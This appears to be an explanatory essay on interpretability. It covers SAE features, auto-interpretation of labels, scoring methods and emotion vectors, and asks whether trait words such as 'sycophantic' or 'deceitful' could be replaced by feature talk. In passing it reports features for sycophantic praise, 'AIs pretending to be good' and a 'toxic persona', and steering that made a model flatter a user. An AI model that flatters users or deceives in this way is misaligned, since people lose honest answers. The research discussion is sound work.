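# Character words in the names of interpretability features

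## Features, their names, and the proposal to replace talk of character

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the machinery inside it. Researchers break the internal activity of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, into components called features, then work out which features matter when the model produces a given text. Many features have everyday names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, or immunology. Others have trait labels, which are names that use words for character, emotion or intention, such as "sycophantic praise" or "secrecy".

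People also describe whole models in terms of character, without referring to features. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, an undated blog post, Goedecke writes that OpenAI's GPT-4o really is more obsequious than its o3, and readers can understand this without training in machine learning. People can therefore describe the same conduct in technical terms or in the much older vocabulary of character. Researchers took some of the technical terms from that older vocabulary, so it isn't obvious that the technical terms can eventually make it unnecessary.

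### From activations to numbered latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list at each layer. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. If the list has D numbers, the activation is a point in a space of D dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the D numbers. Many researchers assume that models represent concepts as directions, and that models fit in more directions than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles to each other.

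From here on, "feature" means one such direction, treated as a single unit of what the model represents or computes. The word also has a second use, which causes trouble. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers sometimes mean the thing inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes the thing it represents, the content. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in a space of activations and the content is the bridge itself.

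Single neurons are a poor guide to these directions. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in earlier layers, they found that for 82% of the features even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. To get at the directions they trained a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first one's activations. An SAE does its work in two lines. The first turns an activation x into a list f of latent activities, and the second rebuilds the activation from that list:

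f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices of learned numbers, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f is much longer than x, and each place in it is one latent. Each latent has its own column in W_d, and that column is a direction in the model's activation space. So the second line amounts to a recipe: start from a fixed baseline, then add so much of this direction and so much of that one. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

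loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the total activity of all the latents, weighted by λ, which encourages the network to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an SAE without the second term could reproduce the activations without separating anything, and one with λ set too high loses information. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each f_i in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, by shrinking f_i and lengthening the direction to match.

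They trained three of these dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The loss used to train an SAE consists of an error and a penalty, and training produces matrices and offsets, with a number for each latent. None of this contains words. Even the number is arbitrary, because reordering the latents, along with their rows and columns in the matrices, leaves the loss exactly the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, identifies a latent by its model, SAE and index, and treats the short label beside it as an "anchor" for the reader. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) prints a sample in this style, in which latent 7827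 in layer 25 of an SAE for Google's small model Gemma 2 has the description "references to specific tech products and their features". A language model wrote such descriptions after training, from examples of what the latents do, a procedure known as auto-interpretation. One recent SAE variant, *VASAE* (2026), does tie each direction to a vocabulary token during training, but the token is just the one whose vector lies nearest, and it serves as a label.

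The model learned human concepts from human writing. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept has its own latent depends closely on how often it appears in text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. People write a great deal about flattery and deceit, so one should expect some latents to be active on these subjects, whatever the model's own conduct is like.

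There is also no single dictionary. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest of the three dictionaries became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of features that could replace a word like "obsequious" therefore depends on the size of the dictionary researchers choose to train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the model's activity, not as the true features.

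Researchers usually test whether a feature affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. To hold latent i at a chosen value c, for example, they add (c − f_i) times its direction. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set latent 847723 of the smallest dictionary, labelled "sycophantic praise", to five times its maximum, the model heaped praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". The intervention would have had the same effect without the label.

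A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. A first step towards finding one is ablation, which means switching a feature off and measuring how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's basketball team, to which the model answers "Boston". The features for Kobe Bryant and the Los Angeles Lakers had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries and competitors. This looks much like the route a person would take, though the researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Fuller methods also trace the connections between features. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers build a replacement model, in which simpler components imitate parts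 of the original with far fewer activations, and then trace features through circuits to the ones that directly shift the probability of the next token. One such experiment examined how a model finishes a couplet with a rhyme.

Rivals and rhymes are easy to describe without character words. Flattery is harder, which has to do with the kind of word "sycophantic" is.

### What a word for character means

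A trait of character, in the everyday sense, is a lasting disposition to act, feel and reason in a certain way, such as honesty, cruelty, caution or vanity. A person can have a trait while nothing shows it, as an honest man is still honest when he is asleep. One trait also shows itself in many kinds of act. Honesty covers returning a wallet, admitting an unnoticed mistake and declining to praise a friend's bad novel. These acts have no bodily movement in common and no list of them could be complete, but someone who has learned the word can apply it to new cases.

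Trait words often praise or blame too. "Cautious" and "cowardly" can both describe the same retreat. Trait words also explain an act by fitting it to the person. Suppose a shop assistant points out an error in her own favour, and a colleague says that she did it because she is honest. The listener learns very little about what she was thinking at the till, but he learns that the act was typical of her and gets some idea of what she would do with a lost wallet.

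Beliefs and desires differ from character traits, though philosophers often group them all under "folk psychology", the everyday understanding of minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical rule of folk psychology: someone who wants X and believes that Y is the best way to get it will tend, barring certain conditions, to do Y. A belief expresses a proposition that can be false, such as that the shop is shut, but a trait like honesty doesn't express one. Beliefs can also come and go within a minute as evidence arrives, while traits last longer. Emotions, such as a pang of guilt, are passing states like beliefs, and they count as trait labels here only because researchers mix them with character traits when naming features.

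Some trait words imply beliefs and intentions. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical account of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. On that account, a deceptive model is one disposed to do this, so anyone who denies that models have intentions must give up the word or redefine it. But one can consistently hold that models have beliefs and aims without having any settled character.

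### The proposal and the objection

Eliminativism, as a general position, is the view that a family of everyday concepts picks out nothing real and should give way to scientific ones. Its best-known target is belief, and its best-known defender the philosopher Paul Churchland. Aimed at the character of language models, with interpretability as the science that takes over, the argument would run:

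1. Mechanisms inside a language model cause its behaviour.
2. Features and circuits describe those mechanisms.
3. So features and circuits explain the behaviour, and talk of the model's character is redundant.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes what researchers hope to show more than what they have shown. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Even if features do eventually explain the behaviour, it doesn't follow that talk of character is redundant.

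Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss arguments that some non-mental explanation makes talk of an AI system's mind superfluous. They say such an argument succeeds only if the mental and non-mental explanations compete, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other (Competition), and the non-mental one is better (Better Explanation). They think both conditions are harder to meet than people suppose. A neurophysiological explanation of why someone reached for a glass doesn't obviously compete with the explanation that she was thirsty, so anyone who claims that the two kinds of explanation compete in a language model must either say the same of humans or explain the difference. As for which is better, "it is just matrix multiplication" fits every output equally and so predicts none in particular, whereas crediting a model with a theory of mind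 predicts how it will do on further tests.

This second reply has less force against features than against matrix multiplication, because a feature account can make predictions, such as that turning up feature 847723 will make the model gush. So an eliminativist who argues from features has a stronger case on Better Explanation than the people Grzankowski and colleagues had in mind, but no stronger a case on Competition. However, "gush" is a character word, and the feature's label is what justified the prediction.

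Whether talk of a model's character is redundant also depends on what "redundant" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of eliminativism. Psychiatry dropped demons because they turned out not to exist. Weeds do exist, but botany doesn't use the category because it reflects what gardeners dislike and cuts across botanical kinds. Talk of a model's character could fail in either way, and the second seems likelier, if a word like "obsequious" turns out to cover a jumble of unrelated mechanisms. Reduction is easily mistaken for elimination, but it keeps the thing it explains. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they kept light in the new theory. Likewise, a researcher who announces that sycophancy in Claude just *is* a certain direction has reduced the trait without eliminating it.

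Nobody seems to have used features to defend the whole proposal to replace talk of character, but various people hold parts of it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, collects what he calls architectural debunking arguments, which hold that a complete non-mental account of how a language model works leaves no need to mention a mind. His examples include Michael Wooldridge's remark that such a model is "just a statistical algorithm" and Gary Marcus's comparison with autocomplete. However, these writers are denying thought or understanding rather than character, and they argue from the fact that the models predict text, not from features.

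Shevlin's reply resembles that of Grzankowski and colleagues. Almost any intelligent system can be described at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, and a true description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. But he concedes that some everyday concepts, such as nausea, are "deep", meaning that they apply only if the underlying mechanism is of the right kind. Facts about the machinery can therefore rule them out. He counts belief and desire as shallow. He doesn't classify character traits, but by his test "obsequious" looks shallow, since we call people obsequious because of how they treat their superiors, without considering their nervous systems. "Guilt" looks deep. If that's right, the eliminativist has a better chance of replacing emotion labels than character traits.

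Other writers stop well short of elimination or go the opposite way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that describing a model in terms of intentions is no evidence that it has any, but this leaves people free to use such descriptions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that features, combined with a theory of understanding, support the claim that models understand things. Goedecke raises almost exactly the eliminativist's question, whether interpretability means that people can stop talking about AI "personalities", and thinks it does not. He thinks interpretability is to models roughly what neuroscience is to people, and isn't rich enough to replace the everyday way of talking.

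The dependence objection is a different complaint. It leaves the levels of description alone and looks at what the replacement is made of:

1. To put features and circuits in place of talk of character, researchers must identify the relevant features and understand what they do.
2. They identify or understand those features through trait labels.
3. So the account presupposes the concepts that it claims to replace.

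Friedman and Duede come close to this point when they observe that interpretability methods typically map directions and circuits onto the categories of folk psychology, and that researchers have difficulty keeping their own preconceptions out of the result. They cite work on a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to look for a representation of each square, and their results depended heavily on whether they sorted the board by black and white or by "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability should start from careful study of behaviour, which differs from the conclusion above. Their example also gives the eliminativist a little support. The researchers were able to replace the pair of concepts they began with, so people don't have to keep the words they first bring to a model.

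### Four ways of needing a word

The objection's weak point is the "or" in its second premise. Identifying a feature through a word is different from understanding it through a word, but "presupposes" in the conclusion covers both. Suppose a physician in 1700 wants to study seizures and finds patients by asking the priest which parishioners are possessed. His research depends in one sense on the concept of a demon, but his theory of seizures need not include demons. At least four kinds of dependence need to be distinguished.

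A researcher may need a word *to find* a feature. Nobody can inspect 34 million latents one by one, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts about a concept they already had in mind. In some cases they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good". The word matters only to how the feature was discovered, since somebody who came upon it by accident would find the same direction in the matrix.

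The second need is for a word *to refer to* the feature. This word is the easiest to do without, since the model, the SAE and the index already identify the latent. Templeton and colleagues describe automatic labels as a kind of "variable name". A program runs the same whatever its variables are called, but it is hard to read if they are called v1 to v900. Feature names are similarly convenient, but they aren't needed to identify the feature.

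*Understanding* a feature means grasping what its examples have in common and what it will do in a new case. A label used for this purpose is a hypothesis, and it can be false. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automatic labels don't match what they do when active or under steering. The texts that most activate latent 847723 include a toast to the Emperor Nero, a flunkey addressing "your Czarness" and someone telling his master that his wisdom is unquestionable. Even without the label, a reader who sees what these texts share, and can say whether a gushing letter of reference would belong with them, seems to be using the concept of sycophancy. A duller description, such as superlatives addressed to a person of higher rank, might work as well, but that has to be tested on particular features.

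Last, a character word is needed to state what the feature explains. Williams and colleagues stress that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon, some behaviour that calls for explanation. If the question is why GPT-4o is more obsequious than o3, an answer consisting only of numbered latents and connection strengths still answers a question about obsequiousness. An eliminativist can try to rewrite the question, perhaps by asking why one model agrees with users' false statements more often than the other on a fixed set of prompts. That difference is measurable and can be described without character words. But the new question may be narrower than the original, because a trait can appear in indefinitely many kinds of act and the fixed set covers only some of them.

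In practice, the four kinds of need can occur separately. A search that starts from the word "deceptive" can lead to a feature that a plainer description fits better, in which case the trait word was needed only to find the feature. Somebody can also find a feature purely by its effects on the output and be unable to make sense of it until a trait word comes to mind. The first two kinds of need are consistent with treating trait labels as temporary aids that can be dropped once the work is done. Only the third and fourth could show that character concepts are indispensable, and only if every attempt at a plainer description or question leaves something out.

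## How a numbered feature gets a name

In a large dictionary, nearly all the names come from auto-interpretation, in which a language model writes the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to single neurons in GPT-2. Later researchers used it on SAE latents with few changes.

### From a pile of texts to a phrase

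Researchers run a large amount of ordinary text through the model they are studying and record how active the neuron or latent is on each token. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), a set of class notes on the method, Bills and colleagues used 50,000 texts and kept the 20 on which a neuron was most active. They gave GPT-4 these texts, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The model that writes the label is called the explainer.

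Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each latent, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active. They put brackets around the active tokens, list the activation strengths underneath, and give the result to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They tell the model to summarise the patterns in the examples, avoid lists of possible interpretations, and keep the answer "short and concise". A million labels cost about $200 this way.

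Thirty-two tokens is around two dozen words, which is plenty for a latent that responds to a place name but barely enough for one that responds to deceit. A reader often can't tell a lie from a sincere statement without knowing what really happened, and that may be on the previous page. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on latents that depend on longer stretches of text. If the explainer's label is "deceitful", it may be a guess about a scene that wasn't in the excerpt.

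The choice of snippets also changes the label. For one latent, the most active snippets led to a label about a buffer as something that "separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Snippets from the whole range of activity led to a messier label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, but it was more accurate for telling active texts from inactive ones (93% against 74%). For another latent, the most active snippets gave the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 89%. The mixed snippets gave a muddled label about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. So if a latent's most active texts are full of swindlers and its weaker ones are about ordinary mix-ups, an explainer given only the most active texts will probably write a label about swindlers.

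The explainer also has to answer in human words, even if none fit. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* says that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model labelling a similar library of concepts may give "fluent names to statistical patterns" that match nothing people recognise. Its remedy is to check that the words most strongly associated with a concept point to a recognisable meaning, and that the machine's label names this meaning at least as well as labels that people write independently.

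### Scoring the phrase

To test a label, Bills and colleagues gave it to another model, the simulator, together with a text. The simulator had to predict from the label alone how active the neuron would be on each token. If a_t is the real activity on token t and s_t is the predicted activity, the simulation score is the correlation between them:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

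Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. The score measures only this linear relation, so a simulator whose predictions are all double the real activations still scores 1.

In a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, Bills and colleagues also replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 was running and measured how much the model's output changed. A label scored 1 if the output stayed the same and 0 if it changed as much as it would with the neuron fixed at its average activity. The test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

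The results were modest, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Out of 307,200 neurons, OpenAI counted over 1,000 with a label that scored at least 0.8, and called most of those neurons "not very interesting".

Simulation scores also tend to be too high for broad labels. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word stop" will find every active case (high recall) but also predict many false ones (low precision), and the correlation can still be high.

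Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests in which a model, the scorer, uses the label to sort texts. In detection, the scorer sees the label and five texts at a time, and marks each text in which it expects the latent to be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are bracketed, and the scorer judges whether the brackets are in the right places. With equal numbers of right and wrong cases, guessing would be correct about half the time. For 100,000 latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels against real texts. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

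Detection seems the fairest of the three to trait labels, because the scorer only has to judge the text as a whole. A lie usually runs through a whole sentence, and it's hard to say which token in "I was at home all evening" is deceitful.

None of these scores is very stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs for two models, keeping the latents fixed and varying the rest of the procedure. Detection scores were the most stable, and fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout. But even with detection, the ten best-scoring latents on one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a label without changing its meaning affected simulation and detection scores much less. High scores can also be misleading, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023)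 and *FADE* (2025) both found.

### What the latent makes the model write

The labels described so far are based on the texts on which a latent is active. Researchers can instead base a label on how the latent affects what the model writes next.

In its last step, a model multiplies its activation by a matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the likelier the model is to write that token next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply this step to a latent's direction v on its own:

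w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The model always applies LayerNorm, a rescaling, just before the last step. The largest numbers in w belong to the tokens the latent promotes, and the smallest to the tokens it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top and bottom 50 tokens to an explainer, which writes a label without seeing any texts. In a variant of the method, they amplify the latent while the model processes random snippets and list the tokens whose scores change most.

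Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, print some of these lists for Google's Gemma 2. One latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and other words for cold. Another, number 2250 in layer 27, promotes "trusted", "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". This should concern anyone who names traits this way, because the latent clearly has something to do with trust, but the list doesn't show whether turning it up would make the model write about an honest person or a dishonest one.

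Only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens, by thresholds that Liu and Deng set after looking through samples. For those latents, the list of promoted tokens seems to be an accurate guide to what they do. When Liu and Deng switched one off, the score of its top token usually moved far more than when they switched off a comparable latent without a coherent list.

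Steering gives more evidence about a latent than a list of tokens does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues start the model with an opening such as "I think", turn the latent up and let the model write up to 25 tokens. They do the same with two other latents chosen at random, then ask a judge model which of the three batches of text fits the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 latents, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels written from activating texts and 56.5% with labels written from promoted tokens. Labels from activating texts were generally better at predicting which new texts would activate the latent, as expected.

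Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the label from the output was more general, in another 23 the labels described different aspects of the latent that made sense together, and in 13 they had no clear relation. One latent, for example, is active on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words about reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it.

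A trait label can therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. "Deceitful" might mean that a latent is active when the model reads about deceit, or that it makes the model write about deceit. Neither is the same as the model deceiving someone. Researchers at OpenAI chose the latent they call "toxic persona" for its effects on behaviour and named it afterwards. Others skip the examples and use a model called an activation verbalizer to put an activation directly into words.

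### Two labels for one latent

*The latent, texts and numbers in this example are invented.*

Suppose the narrator of a novel reports that Martin took the money, and a few lines later Martin tells his sister that he never touched it. If an SAE latent is active on passages like this, an explainer might label it "deceitfulness" or, equally, "dialogue in which a speaker contradicts the narrator".

In this simplified example, each text has a single number for the latent's activity, and the scorer uses each label to predict either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive).

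| Text | Latent's activity | Prediction from "deceitfulness" | Prediction from the plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5. A character lies about something the narrator has reported | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–10. A recipe, a bus timetable, a match report, a tax form, a weather forecast | 0 for each | 0 | 0 |
| 11. A witness, in good faith, tells the police the wrong colour for a car that the narrator has described | 7 | 0 | 1 |
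| 12. A child insists it is Tuesday after the narrator has said it is Wednesday | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 13. A company memo on how to hide a fault from customers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 14. A car dealer misleads a buyer while saying only true things | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two labels lead to identical predictions on the first ten texts, so no score can distinguish them there. Both get 10 out of 10 on detection and have a correlation of 0.96 with the latent's activity.

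Real tests can easily produce ties like this, because researchers usually compare a latent's active texts with random ones, and a random text is more likely to be a recipe than a story about an honest mistake. Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest taking some of the inactive texts from latents with similar directions, which would give the scorer harder cases.

Somebody therefore has to look for texts on which the labels disagree. Texts 11 and 12 contain a contradiction without deceit, and texts 13 and 14 contain deceit without a contradiction. The plain description is correct for all 14 texts, with a correlation of 0.97. "Deceitfulness" is correct for only 10, and its correlation falls to 0.44. The first ten texts could not have shown that "deceitfulness" was the wrong label.

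If the latent had instead been inactive on the two honest mistakes and had scored 7 and 6 on the memo and the dealer, the labels would have swapped scores, and the evidence would have favored "deceitfulness". If the latent had been active on all four, each label would have scored 12 out of 14. They would have tied again, and both would have been wrong. A better label might then have been "the reader knows something that a person in the text doesn't", which covers lies, mistakes and concealment and isn't about character.

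The words the latent promotes in the output could also help decide between the names. "Lied" and "pretended" would support "deceitfulness", while "actually" and "mistaken" would support the plain description.

The researcher needed the concept of deceit to come up with texts 13 and 14, because they test a claim about deceit. But once the plain description has done better than "deceitfulness", she can drop the word from her account of the latent without losing anything she knows about it. If "deceitfulness" had done better, she could drop it only after finding another plain description that did as well.

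### What pulls towards a trait word

When two labels get the same score, the choice between them depends on the explainer's instructions and tendencies. Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are generally more useful, but they point out that current scores don't account for length.

The explainer's instructions call for a brief answer. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the prompt from Bills and colleagues, in which the explainer has to complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". That leaves room for one main thing, and "deceit" fits well. Paulo and colleagues also show their explainer some sample answers. One set of snippets contains the phrases "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The idioms appear in the snippets, but the positive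 sentiment is an interpretation, and the sample encourages the explainer to offer interpretations too.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to character words. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and can be too general or too specific. But brevity alone doesn't force anyone to use a trait word. "Deceitfulness" has 13 characters, and the plain description in the example has 68. Boggust and colleagues found that real labels had a median length of 55 characters with a prompt like the one Bills and colleagues used, and 139 with a prompt like the one Paulo and colleagues used. The plain description is a little longer than the first median and much shorter than the second.

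The explainer's habits come from human writing. People summing up a character's behaviour in a story tend to say that he is a liar rather than that he contradicts the narrator. A language model trained on such summaries has probably picked up the same habit. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, warns more generally that labels may incorporate the biases of the language model that writes them. The study avoided the problem by labelling features with lists of the objects in the images. This method works well for objects such as bicycles, but not for deceit, which software can't pick out of a picture as an object.

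Explainers add interpretations that the latent's activity doesn't support. Boggust and colleagues describe a latent that is active on variants of the phrase "expected to". Its label included the claim that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. In a test of how well people understood such labels, one participant relied on this claim and wrote a sentence that mentions the phrase without anticipating anything, as an example that wouldn't activate the latent, but the latent was highly active on it. A label like "deceitfulness" involves much more interpretation of this kind, since it implies that the speaker knows the truth and wants somebody to believe otherwise.

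A trait word can also be useful because it covers texts that no short description of their wording would. For example, a latent may be active on texts about a forged will, a false alibi and a husband who lies about working late, and "deceit" describes all of them. To lead to the same predictions, a neutral description would have to spell out much of what the scorer has already learned about deceit from human writing.

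A word that covers too many cases can still get a high simulation score, as with the "stop" latent. Atkinson and Feucht report the criticism that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. A high score for "deceitfulness" might therefore mean that the latent tracks deceit, or only that the word is broad enough to include whatever the latent does track.

People who check labels don't always correct this. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed latents with the help of labels that several explainers had agreed on. One expert couldn't find a common concept in the active texts of latent 582 and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the explainers. The expert noticed several mismatches only after going back to the texts, and then marked the label for revision. Another expert read the explainers' labels before looking at the texts. "Careful" is a mild character word, but starting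 from "manipulative" could anchor a reader in the same way.

Explainers evidently don't always give features character labels, however. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. An explainer looking for emotion could have labelled it "hatred", but the existing label, which was also wrong, was "third-person singular verbs". Paulo and colleagues print the labels of eight latents that were active on an ordinary sentence, and say that they didn't pick the latents for their labels. Most of the labels are about grammar, such as pronouns and verb phrases. The closest to a trait label is about adjectives for a person's expertise. Eight latents from one sentence are very limited evidence.

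Nobody seems to have measured whether explainers prefer trait words. The 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here compare labels for accuracy, stability, length or consistency, without separating labels that use character words from those that don't. To test this directly, a researcher could write a trait label and a plain label for each latent in a set, then score both on texts where the two labels predict different activations. The researcher could then count how often the explainer had chosen a trait word when the plain label predicted better.

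Checking whether a latent's label is stable would require running the explainer several times. Boggust and colleagues gave an explainer different random samples of the same latent's active texts. It wrote identical labels only 12.2% of the time with a prompt in the style of Bills and colleagues, and never with one in the style of Paulo and colleagues. Many of the differences were probably small changes of wording, but a latent labeled "deceitfulness" in one run could well be labeled "contradictory statements" in another, without any change in the model.

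## Searches that begin with a list of trait or emotion words

An SAE produces latents before anyone names them, but researchers can also start with the name. They choose a word, such as "desperate" or "altruistic", collect texts that show the quality, and compute a direction from those texts, so they don't need an explainer to name it. But this method produces a direction for any word, so we learn very little from finding a "guilty" direction in a model until somebody tests it.

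### Subtracting one average from another

Directions of this kind are contrastive vectors. Suppose researchers have a set of texts A with some quality and a set B without it. Let h(t) be the model's activation on text t at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean of h(t) over A − mean of h(t) over B

If both sets cover the same topics in the same proportions, the topics roughly cancel out. Any systematic difference between the sets stays in v, even if it is unrelated to the quality. For example, if all the cruel characters in A happened to be sailors, v would partly represent sailing.

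For example, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a vector for altruism in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, and a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, answered each under five instructions to be altruistic and five instructions not to be. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less, then averaged the differences in activation between the two answers. They steered the model by adding β times this vector at layer 20. In the Dictator Game, where a player divides $100 with someone who has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3.

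The vector clearly affects the money, and that effect is easy to describe without the word "altruism". The researchers needed that word earlier, to write the instructions and to tell the judge what to look for.

### Anthropic's 171 emotion words

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), is the largest study of this kind on emotions. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and started from a list of 171 words. Most are ordinary emotion words, like "afraid" and "grateful", but the list also includes "kind", "greedy", "lazy", "stubborn" and "vindictive", which describe character at least as much as emotion.

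For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories across all the words. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what people did, said and felt in their bodies. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced again carries his headphones and games console to a pawn shop.

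The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then across all the stories for a word. If m_e is that average for emotion e, the vector is

v_e = m_e − (1/171) Σ m_k

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The texts "without" desperation are therefore the whole collection of emotional stories. Judging by the groups into which the researchers later sorted the words, about two-thirds of the list is unpleasant. The "desperate" vector describes how desperate stories differ from the average of a rather gloomy collection, and a more cheerful list would have given a somewhat different vector for the same word.

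They also cleaned the vectors, because some responded to things unrelated to emotion. They took dialogues written to have no emotional content and computed the principal components of the activations on them, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components, u_1 to u_K, to cover half the variance, and removed whatever part of each vector lay along them:

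v_e′ = v_e − Σ (v_e · u_k) u_k

The main findings still held with the uncleaned vectors.

Several checks suggest that the vectors capture more than the content of the stories. On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most include "urgent", "bankrupt" and "desperate" itself, which the stories had to avoid. In a stricter test, a user says he feels great, has just taken some Tylenol and is no longer in pain. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, so frightening words can't explain the increase.

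### Does the model prefer what it finds blissful?

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to criminal, and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

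Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the vectors activated on the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

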